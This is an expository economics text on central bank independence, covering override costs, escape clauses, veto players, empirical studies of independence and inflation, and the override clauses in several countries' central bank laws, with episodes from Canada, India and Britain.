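The figure of 2.85 also helps to settle whether overruling a central bank should be cheaper in an emergency. Suppose c were high in ordinary years and zero in a crisis. The conservative banker would then do exactly what the government wanted in a crisis, and the expected loss would again be 2.85. That is only 0.06 better than a flat cost of 0.56. To get this small gain, somebody would have to certify that there is an emergency, and a government that could obtain a false certificate would have a free override in any year it liked. With a flat cost nobody needs to certify anything. Kydland and Prescott left open who should declare an emergency, and here the government does it at its own expense, which it will accept only when a lot is at stake. (The discount is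 worth more if the flat cost is much too high. At c = 4 it would cut the loss from 3.25 to 2.85.)

An escape clause can fail in a way that Lohmann's banker avoids. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1996) considers governments that promise a fixed exchange rate and suffer politically if they change it. Such a clause can raise welfare, but it can also produce far worse outcomes than a permanently fixed rate, and a country may shift suddenly between the good and bad outcomes.

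The running example has the same problem. Suppose the penalty for breaking the zero-inflation rule is 1. If people expect the bank to keep the rule in ordinary years, breaking it would gain the bank only 0.55, so the bank keeps it. But if people expect the 1 percent inflation that occurs under full discretion, zero inflation would cause a slump. Breaking the rule then gains the bank 2, so it breaks the rule every year. Both beliefs prove correct. If the penalty is a real loss, society's expected loss in the second case is 4.80, compared with 4.60 under a rigid rule. The penalty must be more than 2 to rule out the second case.

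Lohmann's central banker makes partial concessions to the government, which is enough to prevent the trap in this example. If people expected 1 percent inflation and c were 1, she would allow only about 0.3 percent in an ordinary year. People would see that they had expected too much and lower their expectations until ordinary years had no inflation.

### How much the government has to know

Mihov and Sibert find it implausible that a government could choose the banker's preferences and the override cost precisely. The example gives some reason to worry less about setting the cost. Any cost c between about 0.07 and 4 does better than Rogoff's best banker, and the expected loss hardly changes between 0.4 and 0.7. But the cost can vary this much because the gap between an ordinary year and a disaster is large. When shocks of ±1.9 come every year, the banker who aims for zero inflation is too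 tough, and the government would have to find a milder one before an override helped.

The right cost also depends on the strength of the temptation, k. If k is 2 instead of 1, the best override cost is four times as high, about 2. A government that kept it at 0.56 would have average inflation of about 1 percent, because the threat of an override would again affect policy in ordinary years. The temptation can also change. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, models a change in the labour wedge, a measure of the distortions that hold employment down. If the wedge widens permanently and unexpectedly, and the central bank cannot commit, inflation jumps, then falls back partway and stays permanently higher than before. They calculate that society loses a lot compared with inflation targeting. Their model is more elaborate than the one here, but in both, a stronger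 temptation makes commitment more valuable.

Flood and Isard thought that governments might have to find the right penalty by experiment. This would be slow, because in the example a crisis happens about once in ten years. If the banker always gives way in time, the government never learns how much an override would have hurt it.

Mihov and Sibert also raise a problem that Rogoff saw with wars, that nobody can define an emergency precisely in advance. British law, for instance, lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances". This is less of a problem for Lohmann's flat cost, which doesn't require defining an emergency, as long as the cost is the same whatever excuse the government gives.

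They propose a committee instead. In their model, two people set policy together and serve overlapping terms. Some members are hawks, who always vote for zero inflation, and the rest are doves, who want what the public wants. The public can't tell which is which. When a shock is small, a dove in her first term has a reason to vote like a hawk, because people will then expect less inflation and a later surprise will take less inflation to produce. When the shock is large, she gives up the chance to pass as a hawk and votes to respond. If the two members disagree, they settle on a little under a third of the inflation that the dove wants.

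Such a committee keeps inflation low most of the time and still tends to respond to disasters, even though the government has no power to intervene. When shocks are of a size that makes a rigid rule and discretion equally bad, the committee does better than both, whatever the share of hawks. But Mihov and Sibert admit that their way of settling disagreements is ad hoc. If both members happen to be hawks, the committee will ignore any disaster, however large, and nobody can overrule it.

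### When only one side can see the shock

Lohmann's government has to know how bad a slump is before it can judge whether the banker has done enough. *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri 1984) considers a case where outsiders cannot check the central bank's claims. Suppose the quantity of money grows faster than the Federal Reserve had announced. The Federal Reserve explains that people want to hold more money and it is only keeping prices stable. Congress, the administration or private firms reply that it is creating inflation to create jobs. Canzoneri pointed out that they cannot settle the dispute, because the Federal Reserve's claim rests on its own forecast of the demand for money.

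Flood and Isard add that outsiders may be equally unable to reconstruct how the bank reached its decision. They argue that if everyone could observe the shocks and understood their origins, society could simply penalise a bank for departing from the ideal rule.

Hidden shocks can make the override useless. Suppose that in the running example only the banker sees them, and the government must decide without knowing whether this is an ordinary year. A banker who aims for zero inflation will always report that nothing is wrong. If the government overruled her blindly and added half a point of inflation, it would gain only 0.5 on average, which is less than a c of 0.56. It therefore leaves her alone, she never responds to shocks, and the expected loss is 4.60. In practice a government can see unemployment rising, but the bank may know better what is causing it and whether more inflation would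 help.

The government can have private information too, since it may know that its emergency is an excuse when voters and investors do not. If much of the override cost c is political, a convincing excuse lowers it, so c is lowest for the governments best at inventing emergencies. If excuses lowered c from 0.56 to 0.125 in every kind of year, the expected loss would rise from 2.91 to 3.13. A flat cost removes the need for someone to certify emergencies only if that cost does not depend on whether people believe the emergency is real.

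Later economists asked instead how much freedom to give a bank that has private information. *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model* (Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara, 2017) models a bank that acts on such information and cannot commit itself to future policy, so society restricts what the bank may do over time. These restrictions limit the damage in advance, so society does not have to judge each decision afterwards.

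### Committing now or later

In Lohmann's model, the government chooses its banker and its override cost once, before any shock occurs. A real government can also wait and commit later. *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) adds this choice to a similar model. Each year the government sees the current shock and decides whether to bind itself permanently to zero inflation. If it does, it can't respond to this shock or any later one. If it waits, people expect higher inflation for another year, but the government can respond to the current shock and still commit next year.

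Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value". A firm that builds a factory now, for example, loses the chance to see how the market develops before committing, so it may sensibly wait even when the factory looks profitable on average.

In the numerical example, k is 1, society gives inflation twice the weight of output, and shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about one percent of output. If the government had to choose permanently between the rule and discretion, it would choose the rule, whatever the current shock. But if it can wait before committing, it waits whenever the shock is larger than about 1.02 in either direction, which happens in 30 percent of years. The probability that it goes five years without committing is about 0.25 percent. If the variance of the shocks is ten percent higher, this probability rises to 0.55 percent, because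 waiting is worth more when the future is less certain.

Haubrich and Ritter then let the government abandon the rule after committing to it. The government incurs one cost when it commits and another when it goes back on its commitment, which they call weaselling out. The second cost corresponds to c. Lohmann's model and Flood and Isard's have no counterpart to the first, because in both the old arrangement resumes automatically and at no cost once the crisis is over.

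When committing to the rule and leaving it both have a cost, the government commits only if the current shock is small and leaves only if it is very large. In between, it keeps its current policy. Two years with the same shock can therefore have different policies, depending on which policy was already in place (hysteresis). A higher cost of leaving made the government keep the rule through larger shocks but hardly affected its willingness to adopt it, because it expected to leave rarely. With a higher cost of committing, the government committed in fewer years, and when that cost was high enough, it never committed.

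They see this pattern in the American disinflation under Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Inflation was nearly 9 percent in 1978, before the policy changed. The Federal Reserve then kept policy tight until inflation had settled at around 4 percent in 1982, rather than relaxing as soon as it fell slightly below its 1978 level. A central bank that had simply decided 9 percent was far too high would have done the same, so the episode is weak evidence for their model.

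Their argument is still a reason for a legislature setting an override cost to consider how hard it will be to restore the bank's independence afterwards. If it is hard, a government that takes over in a deep slump will keep control in the milder years that follow, when the economy would no longer have justified an override.

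## Does independence work if the legislature can end it?

In Lohmann's model, the government incurs a penalty, c, if it overrules its central banker, and it cannot change c. A real legislature can lower this penalty by replacing the law it wrote to make the bank hard to overrule with one that makes it easy.

The economist Bennett McCallum raised this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that if a government cannot commit itself to low inflation, the same problem applies to the government and its central bank together. His *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* applied this argument to contracts like the one Walsh had proposed, since nobody makes the government collect the penalty in a year when it welcomes the inflation. Henrik Jensen made a similar objection in 1997. On this view, delegation replaces the government's promise to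 keep inflation low with a promise to uphold the delegation, which it will also break.

McCallum saw no necessary link between a bank's average inflation rate and how strongly it responds to shocks, so he did not conclude that high inflation was inevitable. In the running example, the bank could offset half of each shock and leave out the extra half point that it is tempted to add. A bank that understands why the gain from surprises disappears might do that. But then its restraint comes from its own good sense, and the law that made it independent contributes little.

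### How much protection a delegation needs

The running example shows how large a loss repeal would have to impose on the government to deter it. Under Walsh's penalty of 2 for each point of inflation, inflation is half a point lower than the government would like once everyone has seen the shock. The penalty removes the same half point in ordinary years, slumps and booms, so suspending it would gain the government 0.5 in any year.

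If the government loses nothing by repeal, it suspends the penalty every year, people expect this, and the expected loss returns to 3.80, its level under discretion. If the government would lose slightly more than 0.5 by repeal, it never suspends the penalty and the expected loss stays at 2.80.

Other arrangements need more protection. Rogoff's best banker is safe in an ordinary year if the penalty for repeal is more than about 0.12, but in a slump the government would gain about 3 by removing her. A law that requires zero inflation in all circumstances is even harder to keep, because in a slump the government would gain 24.5 by repealing it.

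| Arrangement | Expected loss if it lasts | Most the government can gain by ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh's penalty | 2.80 | 0.5 |
| Rogoff's best banker | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| Law requiring zero inflation | 4.60 | 24.5 |

The arrangements that serve the public best are also the easiest to protect, since the government has less reason to end them. McCallum is still right that delegation alone cannot create the necessary penalty for ending an arrangement. Without a penalty from some other source, the outcome in all three rows is the same as under discretion.

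### Where the cost of repeal comes from

Independence can work partly because repeal takes time. If wage contracts last a year and a repeal takes eighteen months, everyone will have signed new contracts before the law changes, and the inflation that follows will not surprise them. Kydland and Prescott's proposal for monetary rules that take effect after two years would work the same way. But a government with a good reason to intervene in a slump would also have to wait.

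Repeal is also public, so a government cannot use it to bring about a surprise rate cut, as a finance minister might by privately pressuring the central bank's governor. Lenders can demand higher interest on the day the government introduces the bill.

The third source is the number of people or bodies that must consent to a change in the law. Political scientists call them veto players. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree to a new law, while a British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants.

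A second veto player can hold inflation down even if nothing else discourages repeal. Suppose two bodies in the running example must agree to overrule the banker. One shares the public's preferences (λ = 1), and the other gives output half as much weight (λ = 0.5). The banker wants zero inflation, as in Lohmann's model.

Each year the central banker moves inflation away from zero exactly as far as the stricter body wants. If she stopped short of that, both bodies would want to overrule her. Beyond that point, the more lenient body would like her to go further, but the stricter one would not agree. The policy is therefore the one a banker with b = 0.5 would choose, who is almost exactly Rogoff's best banker, and the expected loss is 3.25. If both bodies shared the public's preferences, the second would add nothing and the loss would be 3.80. Two houses of parliament controlled by one united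 party may therefore protect a central bank little better than a single house would.

In Lohmann's model, the government can always overrule the banker by accepting the cost c, and it is more willing to do so in a worse slump, but a veto player can refuse however bad the slump looks to everyone else. With the two bodies above, inflation in the slump is 2.5 percent and the loss is about 31, compared with a loss of 25.4 with a single government and a c of 0.56. An AI treaty that let its parties overrule the enforcer only by unanimous vote would work the same way, with the most reluctant party in the place of the stricter body.

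### The first statistics

To find out whether independence lowers inflation, economists first had to measure it. Most read central bank laws and scored them. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, describe the index that became standard, which Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti published in 1992. It combines sixteen features of a central bank:

- Limits on lending to the government: half the weight.
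- How governors get and lose their jobs: a fifth.
- Who makes monetary policy: 15 percent.
- The bank's legal objectives: 15 percent.

The index covers 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and gives each country one score for each of four periods. Industrial countries with higher scores tended to have lower inflation. Alesina and Summers (1993) used a similar measure and found what Acemoglu and colleagues describe as a near perfect negative correlation between independence and inflation. Growth was no lower in the countries with independent banks, so some economists called independence a free lunch.

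The pattern did not extend to poorer countries. Debelle and Fischer note that when Cukierman added developing countries to his regression, the coefficient on legal independence became positive, though not statistically significant. Inflation in developing countries was instead correlated with how often they changed central bank governors, which is a better indicator of a bank's independence in practice. But Freytag and Schneider (2007) observe in *Monetary Commitment, Institutional Constraints and Inflation* that the same underlying trouble may cause both the inflation and the governors' departures.

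The definition of independence also helps to produce its correlation with low inflation. Many indices give a bank a higher score if its law makes stable prices the first goal. Debelle and Fischer remark that this makes the correlation almost a tautology, since a bank that must pursue low inflation will presumably have less of it, but not quite one, because a law does not always change what a bank does.

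### What else might explain the correlation

Scoring a law for central bank independence takes judgement. Gabriel Mangano compared two leading indices that had nine criteria and seventeen countries in common. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the two sets of coders agreed completely on only one country, Italy. In nearly 60 percent of the countries, they disagreed about whether the central bank could legally buy debt directly from the government. Mangano judged almost a third of the scores open to serious questions of interpretation. Several later studies found that the link between independence and inflation depends on such scoring choices.

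Forder has long doubted the case for central bank independence, and in *The fallacies of central bank independence* (2022) he calls its spread an extraordinarily rapid revolution. In a 1996 article that Freytag and Schneider summarise, he argued that reading statutes is the wrong way to measure independence because it ignores informal rules and what officials actually do. For instance, a government can fix the exchange rate and leave a legally independent bank with very little to decide. He later suggested that central banks may act to keep their independence. Lohmann's banker does this when she gives way just enough to avoid an override. Such a bank will score highly on every legal index even in years when it largely does what the government wants.

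Campillo and Miron accepted the scores but found that the correlation between legal independence and inflation is not robust once the regression includes other features of the economy, such as its openness to trade or the government's deficit. Crowe and Meade did not find the original correlations in updated data.

Adam Posen proposed that a strong financial sector both wins independence for the central bank and keeps inflation low. Banks and other financial firms tend to dislike inflation because it reduces the value of what borrowers repay them. In this account, which Freytag and Schneider also summarise, the law and low inflation appear together, but the law may not be causing the low inflation.

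If Posen is right, how hard it is to overrule a central bank depends largely on who would defend it. A powerful lobby against inflation would resist any government that interfered, whatever the statute said. Copying the statute would not give another country the same lobby. Others have suggested that culture plays a similar role, and Debelle and Fischer have suggested the same of a national dislike of inflation. Peter Hall offered a rival explanation for Germany alone, arguing that centralised wage bargaining, in which the metalworkers' union set the pattern, did at least as much as the Bundesbank's independence to keep inflation low. But when Havrilesky and Granato added measures of organised labour's power to a cross-country regression, the measures had no significant effect.

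It is also doubtful that independence lowers inflation without reducing output. Debelle and Fischer found that in the disinflation of the early 1980s, the United States lost output of about 1.8 percent of GDP for each percentage point by which inflation fell. Germany lost about 3.6 percent, even though its central bank had a better reputation. In theory, a bank with a better reputation should lose less output, because wages should adjust as soon as it announces its intentions. Across the industrial countries, output losses in recessions were on average larger where the central bank was more independent, as one would expect from Rogoff's model. Studies of average growth can miss these losses because they occur in the bad years.

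### Counting the veto players

These studies mostly tested whether independence lowers inflation, treating independence as the same everywhere. If McCallum's objection can be answered, independence should lower inflation only where repeal is difficult. The economist Philip Keefer and the political scientist David Stasavage tested this prediction directly.

Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, compared independent central banks with fixed exchange rates. They argued that the number of veto players should matter a great deal for central bank independence and not at all for a fixed exchange rate, because a government must get a law changed to end its bank's independence but can often devalue on its own authority. The advantage of a fixed exchange rate is that everyone can see at once when the government abandons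 it. It should therefore help most where the public has trouble telling whether the government or a shock caused inflation.

*The limits of delegation* (2003) develops the theory of how veto players affect delegation. Veto players make any policy harder to change, including a bad one. If a country starts with high inflation and no independent bank, adding veto players may preserve the high inflation. But once the law says that the bank sets interest rates, any veto player who prefers low inflation can protect that arrangement by refusing to change the law. How well this works also depends on who can propose changes and how certain people are about what policy will be if nobody acts.

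They predicted that delegation would increase credibility more in countries with several veto players, and more still where those players disagreed, as in the two-body example above. They also expected such countries to dismiss governors for political reasons less often. Data on political institutions around the world supported these predictions.

Keefer and Stasavage multiplied each country's independence score by a measure of its checks and balances, so that the estimated effect of independence could vary with the number of people who could block a repeal. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the result was that independence was associated with higher inflation unless the checks were strong enough.

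This study is the closest thing in the literature to a direct test of whether the difficulty of override matters, and it supports the reply to McCallum. But it compares different countries at the same time, and countries with many veto players differ from the rest in wealth, history and much else. It also finds that independence goes with higher inflation where checks are weak, though it is hard to believe that independence caused the inflation. It seems more likely that governments with serious inflation passed independence laws to reassure lenders and then ignored them.

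Formal vetoes can't be the whole explanation either. King (2001), in *Distributional Politics and Central Bank Independence*, studied reform debates in New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Australia. Reform was easier where there were few checks and balances, because a determined executive could get the law through quickly. A later executive could presumably repeal it just as quickly, yet the fall in British bond yields in 1997 suggests that investors expected the new arrangement to last.

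King's case studies suggest one reason. Reform went ahead when monetary experts agreed that it was needed and an important politician was willing to champion it. When the experts were divided and politicians saw only electoral risks, the politicians left the law unchanged. A government that wanted to repeal such a law would have to justify itself to the same experts and to bond investors, who have no formal veto but can make repeal damaging for the government.

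### What happened after countries changed their laws

King reports that more than thirty countries increased the legal independence of their central banks in the 1990s, up from three in the 1980s. Researchers could then compare the same country before and after a reform, instead of comparing different countries, such as Germany and Greece.

Acemoglu and colleagues studied central bank reform in 52 countries between 1972 and 2005. They expected reform to work best in countries with middling political institutions. In their model, a lobby that wants inflation, perhaps because its members want cheap credit, pays a politician to provide it. The politician also considers the harm that inflation does to citizens, and gives it more weight in countries with better checks on their leaders. Central bank reform makes it harder for the politician to provide inflation.

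Suppose inflation is 1 when the lobby gets everything it wants, the lobby at first gains as much from each unit of inflation as the citizens lose, and the reform adds a cost of 0.2 per unit. If the politician ignores the citizens, inflation falls from 1 to 0.8, because the lobby can cover most of the extra cost with a larger payment. If the politician gives the citizens a weight of 0.4 and the lobby's money a weight of 0.6, inflation falls from 0.33 to zero. If both weights are 0.5, inflation is already zero before the reform, so the reform changes nothing.

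The same law can thus be a serious obstacle in one country and a trivial one in another. Under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, Zimbabwe gave its central bank its own budget in 1995 and made low inflation its only objective. Hyperinflation followed anyway, because President Mugabe had run out of other ways to reward the army and his main supporters. At the other extreme, Britain's inflation was already low before the Bank of England became independent, which left little room for improvement.

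For the statistical test, Acemoglu and colleagues sorted countries by the average strength of constitutional limits on the executive. They measured inflation as a ratio, π / (1 + π), so that a few hyperinflations would not dominate the results. On this scale, inflation of 8 percent is 0.07 and inflation of 58 percent is 0.37. The table gives the estimated long-run change after a reform, first for all countries and then for the forty whose central bank laws changed during the period.

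| Limits on the executive | Number of countries | Change, all 52 countries | Change, 40 reformers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | −0.023 | −0.097 |
| Medium | 25 | −0.125 | −0.196 |
| Strong | 19 | +0.013 | −0.060 |

Only the two figures in the middle row are statistically distinguishable from zero, the first only narrowly. The difference between medium and strong limits holds up well. The difference between medium and weak limits is less certain, because it disappears in some versions of the test. Also, when Acemoglu and colleagues used measures of corruption or the rule of law instead of limits on the executive, countries in the weak group that reformed also had significantly lower inflation in the long run.

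The size of the effect depends on a country's starting inflation rate. Acemoglu and colleagues translate −0.196 into a fall of 49 percentage points at the sample's average inflation rate of 58 percent. That is a straight-line approximation, and working directly from the ratio gives a smaller fall, to about 21 percent. For a country at the median rate of 8 percent, the same estimate would mean prices falling by about 11 percent a year, which nobody observed. The estimate therefore describes countries that began with very high inflation, and we can learn little from it about the rest.

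These results look different from those of Keefer and Stasavage, who found that more checks made independence work better. Both can be true, because checks protect a central bank law but also restrain the politicians who would have caused the inflation. In a country with strong checks, an independent bank may be well protected and still have little visible effect. Acemoglu and colleagues note that it could also be insuring the country against a future government, and this benefit would not appear in the data unless such a government came to power.

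### Lower inflation, higher spending

A politician who loses control of the central bank may turn to other policies to win support. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the seesaw effect and illustrate it with Colombia. In the 1970s President Misael Pastrana, who had won a disputed election, used the central bank to give easy credit to favoured firms and industries, and inflation accelerated. In the mid-1990s President Ernesto Samper also needed support, after revelations that he had taken money from the Cali drug cartel. The bank was independent by then, so he raised public wages and military spending instead. The bank kept monetary policy tight and largely offset the effect on inflation.

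In the countries with medium limits on the executive, where inflation fell most, government spending tended to rise after reform, though this finding is less robust than the one on inflation. The rise in spending matters because no override took place, so no index would have recorded one. The Colombian government left its central bank alone and got much of what it wanted through spending instead. In the paper's model, this can leave everyone worse off, including the lobby, if the replacement policy is more wasteful than inflation was.

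Politicians can also influence the bank without changing its statute, by appointing allies or pressing a governor to resign. *Central bank independence in Latin America* (Bodea, 2022) describes how central banking became politicised in the region and how governments took back delegated powers to different degrees.

An independent bank can also fail because other institutions work against it. In the early 1980s Israel attempted a strict monetary reform while the government, unions and employers still negotiated wages centrally with little regard for inflation. Freytag and Schneider report that the reform failed. Inflation came down for good only after 1985, when the government adopted a less ambitious programme and let the exchange rate adjust gradually. Freytag and Schneider conclude from four decades of OECD data that legal commitments help stabilise prices if the rest of economic policy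 is compatible with them.

### How much of this is causal

Comparing each country with itself over time controls for whatever stays the same, such as a long-standing dislike of inflation, but not for whatever changed at the same time as the law. In Bolivia, Chile and Greece, inflation began to fall before the central bank became independent. Argentina tied its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform. Korea and Mexico strengthened their central banks as a condition of IMF loans after financial crises, according to King, and eleven European countries did so to join the euro. Governments that pass such laws usually take several other steps against inflation too.

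Acemoglu and colleagues say that their results are correlations and do not show that independence caused inflation to fall. The same is true of Keefer and Stasavage's comparison and of the early indices. No country's central bank was made independent through random assignment. The evidence does count against the simplest version of McCallum's objection, that a law the government can repeal makes no difference anywhere. It fits better with the view that the effect depends on how hard the law is to repeal or ignore, though it cannot rule out Posen's view that the people who defend the law would have kept inflation low without it.

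Between 2021 and 2023, inflation reached about 9 percent in the United States and more than 10 percent in the euro area and Britain, all of which had independent central banks. This does not settle whether independence works, because energy and supply problems contributed to the inflation, and even a well-run bank is supposed to let inflation rise for a while after a supply shock. A fair test would compare countries that faced similar shocks but protected their central banks to different degrees. By law, Turkey's central bank was as free to set interest rates as the others, but the president had dismissed several governors, and inflation passed 80 percent in 2022.

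### When veto players get in the way

Mabbett and a co-author found that having several veto players shields a central bank from interference but can also block the government help it may need in a financial crisis. In countries with several veto players, the bank also operates under legal limits on what it may do to rescue the financial system. It can find ways around these limits, at the risk of criticism and retribution. Some central banks instead cited the limits to make politicians act.

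Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, argue that some countries are better than others both at keeping policies in place and at adapting them, and that a country with more veto players need not be worse at changing course. Their argument draws on the theory of repeated games, in which people who expect to deal with each other again can keep bargains that nobody enforces. In the running example's slump, the stricter body holds inflation to 2.5 percent, while the more lenient one wants about 3.75. The stricter body might agree to a temporary exception if it trusted the other to let the bank go back to normal afterwards. If it expects the exception to become permanent, it has good reason to refuse, even in a slump this bad.

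## What override powers do central bank laws contain, and have they been used?

Some central bank laws make overrides expire automatically. The British Treasury can order the Bank of England to change its monetary policy, but the order lapses after 28 sitting days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. The Bank then regains its powers without a vote.

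Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India also let ministers overrule the central bank without changing the law. No government has formally used any of these powers over monetary policy. The United States and the euro area have no such power, so politicians there can lawfully overrule the central bank only by changing a statute or a treaty.

| Central bank | Who decides | Trigger | Publicity | Time limit | Role of parliament | Known use |
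|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Disagreement over monetary policy | Immediate publication | A period stated in the directive | Receives the directive within 15 days | None |
| Australia | Governor-General, on ministers' advice | Failure to agree | Order and both sides' statements | None | Receives the documents | None, but two reported threats |
| New Zealand | Governor-General, on the minister's advice | None stated | Published order | 12 months, renewable | Receives the order | None |
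| Britain (1998 power) | Treasury | Public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" | Order laid before Parliament | 28 sitting days, or three months with approval | Both Houses must approve | None |
| India | Central government | Public interest | None required | None | None | None, but reported consultation in 2018 |
| United States | Congress and the president | None | Public statute | None | Must pass the law | New goals for the Federal Reserve in 1977 |
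| European Central Bank | Every EU member state | None | Public treaty | None | Most national parliaments must ratify | None |

### What each clause allows

Canada has the simplest override clause. The Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the finance minister and the governor to consult regularly. If they still disagree about monetary policy, the minister can give the governor a written directive "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period", and the bank must comply.

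Australia's section 11 has more steps, as Morris (2025) explains in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*. The treasurer and the bank's board first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position. The treasurer can then recommend a policy to the Governor-General, who acts on the advice of ministers and can order the bank to adopt it. Finally, the treasurer must tell the bank that the government accepts responsibility for the policy, and put the order, the government's explanation and the bank's statement before both Houses of Parliament.

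New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 let the government replace the goal of stable prices with another economic goal for up to twelve months at a time. The government could not order a particular interest rate, and the bank still chose how to pursue the new goal. The act that replaced the 1989 law in 2021 keeps a similar override. Even during an override, the bank keeps this choice of method, which Debelle and Fischer call instrument independence, whereas a Canadian directive can take it away.

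In Britain, the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury give directions on monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. When members of Parliament asked what those words meant, the minister responsible did not think sterling's exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would have qualified, but she thought something like the Gulf War, with its effect on oil supplies, might (Salib and Skinner, 2020, *Executive Override of Central Banks*).

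An older British power, in the 1946 act that nationalised the Bank, let the Treasury give it directions with almost no conditions. The Treasury had to consult the governor, though a telephone call might have been enough, and to consider the direction necessary in the public interest. It did not have to tell Parliament. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor who introduced the power, defended the secrecy by pointing to the possibility of war. Parliament excluded monetary policy from the power in 1998. India adopted almost the same wording in section 7 of its central bank law when it nationalised the bank, and still has the broad version.

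In the United States, section 10(6) of the Federal Reserve Act looks like an override. If a power of the Federal Reserve appears to conflict with the powers of the Treasury secretary, the Federal Reserve must exercise it under the secretary's "supervision and control". Salib and Skinner trace these words to a senator who, in 1913, wanted to protect the Treasury's existing work, including choosing where to deposit public money, from the new institution. The attorney general at the time read the clause narrowly, and in 1956 a review for the Senate banking committee recommended repealing it as obsolete. Salib and Skinner think that only a very strained reading could turn it into a power over interest rates. The wording is still loose enough that a determined government might try to use it that way.

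At the other extreme, Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the European Central Bank to take instructions from any government, and all 27 member states would have to ratify any change to that article.

### How the procedure adds to the cost

When a government publishes its order, lenders can react at once, as they can to a public repeal. Voters also know whom to blame, whereas a minister who pressures a governor in private can deny it later. Australia's law goes further by requiring the government to state explicitly that it accepts responsibility.

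The bank's own statement may matter even more, because an override does the government less political damage when its excuse is convincing. In Australia, the government has to publish its case alongside the bank's. If the government is using a supposed emergency as an excuse, the bank can point this out in a document that newspapers will quote. The bank will find it hard to argue that nothing is wrong when unemployment really is soaring, so an override will then do the government less damage.

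In Haubrich and Ritter's model, a government may keep control after the crisis has passed. If the override has an expiry date, the government has to renew it or control returns to the bank. An expiry date also affects the inflation people expect. In the running example, if people think the government will still be in charge next year, they expect 1 percent inflation even in an ordinary year, and society's loss in that year is 2 instead of about 1.1.

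The British requirement for a vote in both Houses is a limited check, because a government with a secure majority will normally win in the Commons. But the vote does give Parliament an opportunity to scrutinise the order. The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who oversee the Treasury and the Bank, has indicated that it would urgently question the chancellor and the governor before Parliament decided. The order can take effect immediately, so this scrutiny does not delay the response to a crisis.

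The requirement of "extreme economic circumstances" limits the Treasury less than it appears to, because the Treasury itself judges whether circumstances are extreme, and Salib and Skinner expect that a court would be slow to overrule that judgment. The requirement probably helps most by giving critics a standard to hold the government to.

### Why Canada has a written directive

In 1961, Canadian law gave the government no way to order a change in monetary policy. The Bank of Canada's governor, James Coyne, had kept monetary policy tight while unemployment rose to about 7 percent, and had criticised the country's economic policies in a series of speeches. John Diefenbaker's government had earlier told Parliament that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility.

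The finance minister, Donald Fleming, asked Coyne to resign. One reason he gave was that the bank's directors had raised Coyne's pension. Coyne refused and took the dispute to the press. He held office during good behaviour, so the cabinet could not dismiss him over a disagreement. The government instead introduced a bill declaring his position vacant. The House of Commons passed it, but the Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, heard Coyne's side and rejected it in July. Coyne considered his name cleared and resigned.

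His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on terms he made public. The bank would run monetary policy day to day, but if a serious disagreement persisted, the government would have the right to direct the bank and would have to take responsibility for the result. A governor who could not in good conscience carry out the direction should resign. Parliament wrote the power of direction into law in 1967.

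This settlement increased the government's power, but it also meant that ministers could no longer tell voters that interest rates were someone else's responsibility. A minister who can order a different policy and does not has accepted the existing one. Rasminsky's terms also discouraged overrides, because a directive might well lead to the governor's resignation.

The terms had governed relations between the bank and the government for about six years before they became law. *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* stresses that such agreements, and the personalities involved, have been vital to the relationship, and that measures of independence based only on the law miss them.

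### How close India came in 2018

Section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act allows the government to issue directions to the bank only after consulting its governor. In 2018 the government appears to have consulted the governor but not issued a direction.

According to Indian press reports, the finance ministry sent the bank several letters that autumn asking for the governor's views under section 7. The letters reportedly dealt with relief for indebted power companies, the bank's restrictions on weak state-owned lenders, and the bank's own capital, some of which the government wanted. Interest rates were not the main issue. In late October a deputy governor, Viral Acharya, gave a speech warning that financial markets punish governments that do not respect a central bank's independence. A few days later the finance ministry said publicly that it respected the bank's autonomy within the law,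 and it issued no direction.

The governor, Urjit Patel, resigned in December, citing personal reasons, and the government replaced him with a former finance ministry official. By the end of the next August, the bank had lifted the restrictions on several lenders and agreed to transfer a record 1.76 trillion rupees to the government. An expert committee led by a former governor had worked out how much capital the bank needed, so the transfer does not prove that the bank gave in. But the government got much of what it wanted with no override on record.

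On paper, section 7 is one of the easiest overrides in the table to use, since it requires no publicity, expiry date or vote. In practice, using it was risky because nobody had done so before. Investors had no precedent for judging what a first direction would mean, and many took reports of even a consultation as a bad sign.

### When a crisis makes the override dearer

Britain's 1946 power had a similar problem. In 2007, as the financial crisis began, the chancellor, Alistair Darling, wanted the Bank of England to lend more freely to banks in trouble. Salib and Skinner report that he asked his officials whether he could use the 1946 power, which still covered emergency lending. They told him it might be legally possible, but he decided that a public row with the governor would be disastrous during the crisis. His successor, George Osborne, agreed that overruling the governor would have added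 to the chaos.

The models of override assume that its cost is the same in good years and bad. In 2007 the crisis raised the cost, because a quarrel between the Treasury and the Bank could have frightened depositors further. In the running example, a cost of 0.56 in ordinary years and 4 in a crisis gives an expected loss of 3.25, the same as a cost of 4 in every year. The lower cost in ordinary years doesn't help the government, because it should leave the bank alone in those years.

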